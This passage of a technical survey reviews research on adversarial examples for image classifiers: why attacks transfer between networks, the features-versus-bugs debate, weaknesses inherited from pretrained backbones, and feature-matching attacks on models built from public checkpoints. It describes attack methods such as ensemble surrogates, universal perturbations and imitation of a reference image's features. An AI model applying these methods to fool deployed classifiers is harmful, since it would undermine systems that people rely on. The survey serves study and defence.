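Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in the same 2013 experiments that introduced adversarial examples. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained three small fully connected networks. The first was the surrogate. The second was trained on the same half of the data but had hidden layers of different sizes, and the third had the surrogate's layer sizes but was trained on the other half. The table gives the two targets' error rates on altered test digits. The size of a change is its root mean square per pixel, on a scale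 from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digits | Same data, different layer sizes | Different data, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the surrogate (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The attack still worked, though less well, when the two networks had no training images in common. Its success also depended heavily on the size of the change, because an example that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, where the label changes, often does not cross the target's.

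Those earlier networks had no convolutional layers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five public CNNs trained on ImageNet: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five classified the 100 test photographs correctly before the attack. An untargeted attack on one network, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness steps, caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images in another. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33%, so part of the effect came from the size of the change. Changes of 1.2 to 1.6 steps still fooled the attacked network every time, but they caused errors on at most 16% of the images in the other networks.

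A change of 23 steps is far above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which limits the root mean square to 4 steps, so these transfer rates do not apply to attacks within that budget. The same caution applies to the newer results in *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025), which attacked GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 25 steps. PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled GoogLeNet 93% of the time, and those made on a DenseNet, another CNN, 91%. This confirms that large perturbations transfer easily between CNNs, at least between designs from the mid-2010s. Transfer between CNNs and transformers is often much lower.

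### Why targeted attacks transfer less

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the target output a chosen wrong label. The attack always worked on the surrogate, but the other networks gave the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of the images. Increasing the change to about 31 steps hardly helped.

An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region that the attacked network assigns to the correct class. A targeted attack has to push it into the region for one chosen class among the other 999, and that region must be in roughly the same place in both networks. Often it isn't. When VGG-16 and another network both misclassified an image made with a single step along VGG-16's gradient, they gave it the same wrong label in only 15% to 21% of cases. That is still far more than chance would produce with a thousand classes, so the networks' errors are related.

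An attacker can improve the odds by attacking several surrogates at once, because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four of five networks, searched for an image that this combination assigned to the chosen class, and tested it on the fifth. Targeted transfer rose to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network they left out, with changes of about 30 steps. Untargeted attacks on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with changes of about 17 steps.

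The researchers also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its networks, training data or list of labels. They judged subjectively that 76% of the examples made on four networks received labels irrelevant to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

Targeted attacks transfer more easily when there are fewer classes. In an experiment described below, with separately trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a targeted PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 transferred 52.1% of the time. Those networks also shared their architecture and training data, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for that rate.

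### When gradients point the same way

A simple calculation shows what transfer depends on. Let g_s be the surrogate's input gradient at an image and g_t the target's. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε takes a step of length ε along g_s. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are identical, so cos θ is 1. At right angles cos θ is 0, and the step has no first-order effect on the target.

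Suppose ε = 0.5 and the target is a two-class network whose gradient has length 4. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy loss is 0.105. The network changes its answer when the correct class's probability falls below 0.5, or equivalently when the loss passes 0.693.

| Angle between the gradients | cos θ | Rise in loss | New probability of the correct class | Result |
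|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (white-box) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.12 | fooled |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | fooled |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.17 | 0.76 | not fooled |

At 85° the attacker would need a step of about 1.7 to fool the target, nearly six times the length needed at 60°. Attacks can therefore still transfer when alignment is poor, but they need a larger step.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this formula and tested it on telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines, random forests and small fully connected networks. Where both classifiers had gradients, they measured cos θ at the unaltered images. Pairs with a higher cosine had more similar perturbations, and the transfer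 attack came closer to matching the damage of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Results on a dataset of Android malware were similar.

The length of the target's gradient, ‖g_t‖, depends only on the target. Demontis and colleagues compared a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of classifier. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The strongly regularised versions had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better.

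They were also better surrogates, on average. A model that fits its training data very closely has a bumpy loss surface, and an attack on it can stop at a peak that exists only in that model. Training the same model on a fresh sample of images moves the peak. The researchers trained each surrogate on ten different samples and found that attacks transferred least from the surrogates whose loss varied most between samples. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked almost as well as the others, so an attacker may need only a small collection of similar images.

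Liu and colleagues saw what may be the same problem in a CNN. For one photograph, VGG-16's region for the correct class contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label. The other four networks had no such hole, so an attack that ends in VGG-16's hole fools only VGG-16.

The formula explains less for large CNNs. The average cosine between the gradients of Liu and colleagues' five ImageNet networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, or angles of about 88° to 89°. If two networks' gradients are equally long, the formula predicts that a step along one network's gradient will be 1% to 4% as effective on the other as a white-box step of the same length. Yet a single step of about 23 brightness levels per pixel along the surrogate's gradient caused errors on 75% to 93% of the images.

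Part of the answer is that a cosine of 0.02 makes the networks' gradients several times better aligned than chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. The rest must come from the loss being nonlinear over such a long step. For one photograph of a fish, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that all five networks gave along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The networks' boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided, and each was closer along the gradient than along the random direction. Gradient alignment can therefore help to compare surrogates, but it doesn't predict how often a large perturbation will transfer.

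### Many directions work

The gradient is the most effective direction for an attack, but other directions close to it may also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many independent directions fool a network at a given image. If an attack needs only a fifth of the effect of a full step along the gradient, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2 will work. For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most 1/0.2² = 25 of them can work. In general, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, where α is the required share of the effect, as long as the image has at least that many values.

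Tramèr and colleagues built these directions for two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. On average, 44.28 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. The adversarial examples thus fill a region with many dimensions, called an adversarial subspace, and the two networks' subspaces overlap.

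The overlap was smaller for two CNNs, with 15.18 directions on the surrogate and 2.24 that transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The attack budget was large, equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit by about 46 brightness steps, so the numbers would be lower for subtler attacks. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against transfer attacks from public networks, looked for a similar structure in 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images. It found some evidence that the perturbations lie in a few dimensions, but only when the surrogate was robustly trained.

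Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The target's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the surrogate's, or 0.63 if the target had been adversarially trained. An attacker who goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often pass the target's as well. This agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that enlarging perturbations made them transfer far more often.

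### Transfer depends on the data

Tramèr and colleagues found that whether two accurate but fragile classifiers share adversarial examples depends on the data. For the task of telling 3s from 7s, they computed the average image of each class and moved every digit by an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the other class's average. This attack requires no surrogate, but it lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a CNN from 99.9% to 76%. All three classifiers had learned to use the direction between the averages, which is a property of the data, although the CNN relied on it less.

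The researchers then changed the data so that transfer failed. They compared a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, with a quadratic one, which can also use products of two pixels. On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. In images of a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in images of a 7, both had the same sign. The product of the two pixels now identified the class, but neither pixel was informative by itself.

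The quadratic classifier learned to use the product, while the linear one could not and still relied on the shape of the digit. Both remained easy to fool, but changing the two centre pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and the usual perturbation fooled only the linear one. To fool both, the attacker had to combine the two changes. For an attack to transfer, then, both classifiers must be vulnerable and must rely on some of the same patterns.

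### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain such shared patterns, which they called non-robust features. These are useful but easily reversed, like the patterns Tsipras and colleagues had built into an artificial task. On their account, separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features because those features are in the data, so an attack that reverses them for one network also reverses them for others.

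Their central experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looks like a dog, but the classifier outputs "cat".
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class, so that the dog is now officially a cat.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

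Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, so a classifier trained on it ought to be useless. The table shows accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
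| Altered images, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call a clean picture of a dog "cat". Yet the new classifier was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned to recognise cats from the faint patterns that the attack had added to other animals, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats.

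To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the altered images, then trained five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. The objection is weaker for the version with fixed wrong labels, because the visible content of those images points firmly to the wrong answer.

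*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that these features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. The paper argues that, if so, robust networks should be better surrogates than ordinary ones, and it reports that they are, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Demontis and colleagues' finding that strongly regularised surrogates work best is consistent with this hypothesis, although they attribute it to smoother loss surfaces.

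### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that not every adversarial example uses shared features. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to attack, and ten more from different random weights. Ordinary targeted PGD moves the image in the direction that makes the attacked network output the chosen class. Nakkiran's method adds a second term to each step, which keeps the other ten networks giving the correct label. This steers the attack away from anything that the ten networks also respond to.

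With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting examples fooled the attacked network in 98.6% of cases, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But they almost never fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list.

| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels after wrong-label training | Accuracy on the shifted labels |
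|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A classifier trained on the examples that did not transfer learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels, as a person would have, and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a task without any non-robust features, in which a network had to tell nearly all-white images from nearly all-black ones. A simple rule can separate the two even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised them changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The effect required both the wrong labels and slight random noise in the pixels. Overfitting to noise in the labels and pixels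 can thus produce adversarial examples even when the data contain no non-robust features.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link with transfer, because when the perturbations lost the ability to transfer, a new network could no longer learn from them. These results are better evidence for the link than the comparison of five architectures, because Nakkiran changed the perturbations and observed both effects. They also mean that "bugs" and "features" explain different examples. Each network has weaknesses of its own, and an attack that exploits only those doesn't transfer to other networks. Standard PGD doesn't avoid the patterns that networks share, so many of its examples transfer.

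### How widely the features are shared

Ilyas and colleagues tested their features only on supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the features help networks that learn without labels. They built one training set with only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier and another with only robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise (a diffusion model). Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images.

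On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust set gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy with supervised training, but only 14.1% with a diffusion model. The robust set gave 88.0% and 86.1% respectively. On CIFAR-10, the worst result among the four methods was 30.7% for the non-robust set and 79.1% for the robust set. Adversarial examples made on a network trained with one of these methods also hardly transferred to networks trained with another.

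Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not general properties of images. Their test is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because they took the features from a supervised classifier, and networks trained in other ways may have non-robust features of their own. But the low transfer between training methods supports a narrower version of the original theory, in which networks share non-robust features when they learn similar tasks in similar ways, and not just because they train on the same photographs.

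Li and colleagues also weakened a second piece of evidence for the theory. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues tested such classifiers with AutoAttack and found that their robustness was limited. Networks trained on the same images without labels were largely not robust under the same test.

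### Same answers, different internal features

Two networks can respond to the same patterns in an image but represent them differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of attack on this basis. An input attack changes the image's pixels, while a representation attack changes the numbers a network computes partway through, which requires access to its internals.

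They consider a network that turns an image x into a list of features φ(x) and computes its score as w·φ(x), where w holds the weights of the final layer. Another network can compute exactly the same score with features Q⁻¹φ(x) and final weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

Since the networks give the same output for every image, any change to the pixels that fools one also fools the other. Adding the same change δ to both networks' features, however, shifts the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which generally differ.

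Suppose network A has the features (2, 5) for an image and final weights (1, 0), so its score is 2. Network B stores the same features in the opposite order, as (5, 2), and has weights (0, 1), so its score is also 2. Subtracting 3 from A's first feature lowers its score to −1 and changes its label. Subtracting 3 from B's first feature gives (2, 2) and leaves its score at 2.

If Q is a random rotation, the attack's effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, averages zero and has variance 1/H, where H is the number of features. With 512 features, this fraction is typically about 4% in size, and the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

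Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all of them to another class. When added to the pixels, the perturbation worked about as often on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. When added to a deeper layer, it worked on the attacked networks but hardly ever on new ones. At the first layer, though, attacks occasionally transferred to some extent. The researchers suggest that the networks' features have not yet diverged much at that depth.

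The perturbations were very large, at least 0.25 per value, or 64 brightness steps if the pixels run from 0 to 1. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how often subtle attacks transfer. But it shows that networks with the same design, data and accuracy can have internal features that don't match. An attacker has no reason to expect separately trained networks to have matching features, but two classifiers built on the same frozen public backbone have identical features and differ only in their final layers.

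## What weaknesses does a fine-tuned network inherit from pretraining?

A shared backbone helps an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights. Pretraining could also make the network easier to fool for an attacker who does have them. Testing this requires comparing a fine-tuned network with one of the same design trained on the same task from random weights, and many studies leave this comparison out. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, for instance, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet CNNs on four standard datasets and attacked them with FGSM and PGD, but trained no network from scratch. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of pretraining from the weakness of any CNN.

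### The same network, trained three ways

Zhang, Sang and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-18 on seven datasets in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (2023). They trained three versions of the network. One started from random weights and was trained on the new task alone. The other two started from ImageNet weights, and the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer of one and every layer of the other. The table gives each version's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and on Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds.

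| Training | Pets | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 40.23% | 57.33% |
| ImageNet weights, final layer fine-tuned | 3.38% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet weights, all layers fine-tuned | 15.70% | 1.34% |

All three versions have the same architecture and task data, so the differences must come from the starting weights and from how far training could change them. The networks that kept the most ImageNet weights did worst.

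A frozen backbone can cause this in two ways. The final layer separates two classes a and b by the gap between their scores, (w_a − w_b) · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w_a and w_b are the weights for each class. An attacker who shifts the features by Δ changes the label once (w_a − w_b) · Δ cancels that gap. The shift may be large because the backbone reacts strongly to tiny changes in the pixels, which is inherited fragility in the strict sense. Alternatively, the gap may be small because ImageNet training did not require the backbone to separate these particular classes. If an attacker can reduce the gap by 6 within the budget, an image with a gap of 8 keeps its label and one with a gap of 4 loses it, even if the backbone is equally sensitive to both. Fine-tuning every layer can correct either problem, which may be why it restored some robustness on Pets, although it restored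 almost none on CIFAR-10.

### Tracing the weakness to ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned networks are fragile because they keep non-robust features from ImageNet, the useful but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. As evidence, they first measure how similar different networks' internal features are. A fine-tuned network's features stay close to those of the ImageNet network, while a network trained from scratch learns different ones. This confirms that fine-tuning preserves much of what the network learned before, but it does not show that the preserved features are the non-robust ones.

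A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that changes a network's answer on most images, gives a more specific test. To build one, an attacker can go through a collection of images one at a time. When the pattern fails to fool the network on an image, the attacker adds the smallest change that makes it succeed, then trims the pattern back to the allowed size. The finished pattern can't depend on the details of any one image, so it must act on features that the network uses across many images.

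Zhang and colleagues found that universal perturbations worked on the network from the first steps of fine-tuning. At that point the network has trained on very few images of the new task, so most of the features that the perturbations rely on must have come from the ImageNet weights. However, a new final layer usually starts from random weights, which could by itself make the network's early predictions easy to disturb.

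The third experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used the original ImageNet network to make perturbations, then added them to images from the new task. The perturbations lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned network but hardly affected the network trained from scratch. Since both networks had the same architecture and had learned the same task, the result links particular weaknesses to the ImageNet weights.

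Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, generated universal perturbations from natural images, without using any medical images, and fooled medical classifiers built by transfer learning. We would expect this if the classifiers still rely on patterns from everyday photographs, inherited from pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the inherited weakness to the difficulty of ImageNet, the limited capacity of the network, and the difference between ImageNet and the new task. In their explanation, a small network can't tell ImageNet's many similar classes apart by robust features alone, so it also learns fragile patterns that raise its accuracy. Because the new task differs from ImageNet, the network then starts fine-tuning with patterns it might never have learned from the new task alone. An artificial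 task built by Tsipras and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation, because a classifier could reach very high accuracy on it only by using fragile features. If the explanation is right, the fault lies in what ImageNet training rewards, so Zhang and colleagues designed a more robust form of pretraining.

### Under a stronger attack

The networks trained from scratch scored surprisingly high. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 57.33%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 in Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's experiments kept only 11.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The higher score suggests a very small budget or an attack that missed many adversarial examples.

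Zhang and colleagues also tested their networks with AutoAttack, and the networks trained from scratch lost most of their accuracy too. On Pets, the network trained from scratch kept 5.61% accuracy and the fully fine-tuned one 1.04%, a gap of less than five percentage points, compared with almost 25 in the first test. On Flowers, the fine-tuned network did better, with 11.35% accuracy compared with 3.48% for the one trained from scratch.

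The reversal may be due to low accuracy on clean images in the network trained from scratch. Flowers has 102 classes and few training photographs of each, so a network trained only on it makes many mistakes even without an attack. This limits its accuracy under attack, which can't be higher than its accuracy on clean images.

These results largely contradict the claim that pretraining makes a network much less robust overall. With or without pretraining, an ordinary ResNet-18 fails on most images under a strong attack, and which version does slightly better depends on the dataset. The evidence that pretraining passes on particular weaknesses is stronger. A network trained from scratch is also fragile, but perturbations made on the ImageNet network hardly affect it, so the two networks share few weaknesses. This difference matters mainly to an attacker who has the public checkpoint but not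 the target's weights.

### When pretraining seemed to help

In an earlier study, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues found the opposite effect. They pretrained CNNs on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another, using five pairs of datasets. In every pair, the fine-tuned network resisted a white-box FGSM attack better than one trained from scratch. A network pretrained on house numbers and fine-tuned on handwritten digits was 84.96% accurate under attack, compared with 50.86% for the network trained from scratch. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 16 brightness steps.

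The two studies used very different baselines. In the digit experiment, the network trained from scratch had 600 labelled images, while the pretrained one had also learned from 604,000 house numbers. Across the five pairs of datasets, the new task had between 74 and 4,800 training images, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Both datasets in a pair had the same classes, either the ten digits or nine kinds of object. Pretraining therefore gave the network many more examples of the classes it would later have to recognise. ImageNet pretraining does this only in part.

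More examples of the same classes should help, according to the theory of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness takes more data than accuracy. The other experiments in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* point the same way:

- With only 50 handwritten digits to learn from, the network trained from scratch kept 71.45% accuracy at a budget half as large, and the fine-tuned one about 85.5%. The fine-tuned network's robustness barely depended on the number of digits.
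- Pretraining on more house numbers, from 1,000 up to 500,000, made the fine-tuned network more robust.
- Pretraining on another set of handwritten digits helped more than pretraining on the same number of house numbers.

The reversal on Flowers fits this pattern, since that task also offers little training data.

The attacks also differed. The 2020 study used only FGSM, a weak attack that can make a fragile network look robust, as it did with the BiT model that PGD reduced to zero accuracy. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning protected its networks against FGSM, but not whether it would have protected them against PGD or AutoAttack.

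Zhang, Song and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned network had shorter input gradients and suggested that its smoother loss made it more robust. But a short gradient can be a sign of confidence instead. For a two-class network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has length

(1 − p) · ‖∇z‖,

where p is the probability of the correct class, z is the gap between the two scores and ∇z is the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels. Suppose p = 0.90 and the network then multiplies all its scores by 2.1. This raises p to 0.99, so 1 − p falls from 0.1 to about 0.01 while ‖∇z‖ grows by a factor of 2.1. The loss gradient becomes nearly five times shorter, yet every image is exactly as far from the decision boundary as before.

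### Fragility learned during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned network might also pick up its fragile features from the new task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) propose this in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, after tracking robustness throughout fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a ViT-Base, pretrained on the larger ImageNet, on five new datasets using seven methods. At frequent intervals, they attacked the network with 15 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255.

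On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on clean images reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps. The early rise was to be expected, because a network that can't yet classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to fragile features that the network learned from the new images and that gave it its last few points of accuracy.

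Robustness fell more steeply on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as telling 200 species of bird apart. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable while accuracy rose by its last two percentage points. Zhang, Sang and colleagues give a similar account, except that the difficult task in theirs is ImageNet rather than the new task.

Li and colleagues did not test where the fragile features came from. Learning new fragile patterns would produce the same curve as relying more heavily on fragile patterns the network already had from pretraining. Their supporting calculation, which models fine-tuning as adding to the weights of a linear classifier, doesn't settle the question either. They conclude from it that changing every weight lets the classifier use weaker features, but full fine-tuning in this model doubles all the weights, which leaves every decision unchanged.

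Li and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods fits better with the idea that fragility is inherited from pretraining. They summarised each method by an area that grows when a network combines high accuracy with high robustness. Training only the final layer gave the smallest area on three of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.06, compared with 0.11 for fine-tuning all the weights and 0.21 for BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added to each unit's sum. Training only the final layer leaves the pretrained layers unchanged, so it should have been among the safest methods if fine-tuning were the only source of fragility. It had also done badly in ResNet-18. However, Li and colleagues studied a transformer and had no network trained from scratch, so their results don't measure what pretraining adds in a CNN.

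### How much the pretraining method matters

If weaknesses come from pretraining, different pretraining methods should leave different weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight ResNet-50s pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. One was trained with labels in the usual way, and the other seven with self-supervised methods, which need no labels and typically train a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph. The researchers tested each network against 18 attacks that make a new perturbation for every image and 16 that make a universal one.

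They then adapted the networks to nine other classification tasks, including Pets, Flowers and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average accuracy over all 34 attacks for four of the eight networks.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | Nine tasks, frozen backbone | Nine tasks, all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 34.50% | 31.15% | 47.63% |
| MoCoV3 | 40.53% | 40.31% | 51.65% |
| SwAV | 32.56% | 32.35% | 46.61% |
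| SimCLR | 32.10% | 33.00% | 45.39% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are generally more robust than those pretrained with labels. With a frozen backbone, all seven self-supervised networks had higher average robustness than the supervised network, but three were less robust on ImageNet itself. After full fine-tuning, the lead of the best method, MoCoV3, shrank from about nine points to four, and SwAV and SimCLR fell behind the supervised network.

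The averages also mix attacks of very different strength. On ImageNet, the network pretrained with labels kept 73.27% accuracy when the attacker could change only one pixel, close to its 76.13% on clean images. But none of the eight networks kept more than 1.2% after 40 steps of PGD that could change each pixel's brightness by at most one level. The choice of pretraining method therefore matters mainly for resisting weak attacks.

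The researchers next ranked the networks by the share of accuracy they lost under attack and asked whether the ranking on ImageNet predicted the ranking on the nine tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Type of attack | Frozen backbone | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for every image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.83 | 0.88 |

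The networks that were weakest on ImageNet were also the weakest on the new tasks when their backbones were frozen. Full fine-tuning largely erased this link for attacks on individual images, but not for universal perturbations. This agrees with the finding that universal perturbations exploit features from pretraining, and it suggests that those features survive full fine-tuning. With only eight networks, a correlation of 0.12 doesn't rule out a moderate link, but a correlation of 0.88 is unlikely to arise by chance. The correlations show that pretraining leaves lasting weaknesses, but they can't show whether it increases their number, because no network in the comparison learned the nine tasks from scratch.

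Some of the weakness may lie in the new final layer instead of the backbone. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much a weak FGSM attack changed the direction of a network's class scores, relative to how much it changed the direction of its features. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen backbone, this ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. The ratio was a much weaker predictor of accuracy loss after full fine-tuning. The researchers caution that the pattern may be specific to FGSM.

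A backbone's robustness in classification is a poor predictor of its robustness in other tasks. When Çağatan and colleagues built networks on the frozen backbones to label every pixel of a photograph, attacks reduced the score on a standard dataset by 73% to 78%, regardless of pretraining method. VICReg, another self-supervised method, was among the more robust on ImageNet, but a person detector built on it lost 84% of its score under attack, more than the detector built on the network pretrained with labels.

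## What can an attacker do with a public checkpoint?

When a developer freezes a public backbone and trains only a new final layer, an attacker can download everything in the target model except that layer, and can attack the model without it.

### The same features give the same label

Write T for the backbone and h for the final layer, so that the target labels an image x by computing h(T(x)). Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a dog and a reference image r that shows a cat. They alter the dog photograph until the backbone gives it the same features as the cat:

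T(x′) = T(r).

Then h(T(x′)) = h(T(r)), so the target gives both images the same label. The attacker doesn't need to know h, the classes, or the developer's training images. Training the final layer for longer doesn't prevent this, because h receives identical numbers for the two images.

An exact match is rarely possible within a small perturbation budget, but a near match can be enough. Suppose the final layer is linear and the reference image scores m points higher for its own class a than for another class b. The altered image also scores higher for a than for b as long as

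‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖T(x′) − T(r)‖ < m,

where w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes. If m is 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 2, any mismatch shorter than 3 preserves the label. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can't check this condition, but can make the mismatch as small as possible.

The argument also applies when the developer freezes only the first K layers. The later layers depend on the image only through the output of layer K, so the attacker matches that output instead. This is harder when K is small, because early layers respond to edges and lines, and a faint change can't turn a dog's outline into a cat's.

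If the developer fine-tunes every layer, the target's features become S(x) = T(x) + D(x), where D is whatever fine-tuning changed. The mismatch in the target is then

S(x′) − S(r) = [T(x′) − T(r)] + [D(x′) − D(r)].

The attacker can shrink the first bracket but can't compute the second. Fine-tuning therefore protects the target only as much as it changes the features, and brief or gentle fine-tuning may change them very little.

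### Imitating a chosen image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, turned this argument into an attack. For a source image x and a reference image r, they searched for the x′ that minimises

‖T_K(x′) − T_K(r)‖, subject to d(x′, x) < P,

where T_K is the output of layer K. The distance d is DSSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and is 0 when they are identical. The researchers chose it because an ℓ2 limit with a similar success rate left more noticeable marks on faces.

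For faces, they set P to 0.003 and could not see the changes. They report an ℓ2 size of 8.17 for these changes, compared with more than 20 in the transfer experiments of Liu and colleagues. If both figures use the same scale, the typical change to a face image is about eight brightness steps per pixel value, whereas the usual ImageNet budget allows at most four.

Wang and colleagues built four classifiers, and in each they froze the number of layers that gave the best accuracy on clean images. They attacked each classifier with 1,000 random pairs of source and reference images. For the untargeted attack, they tried five reference images per source and kept the closest match.

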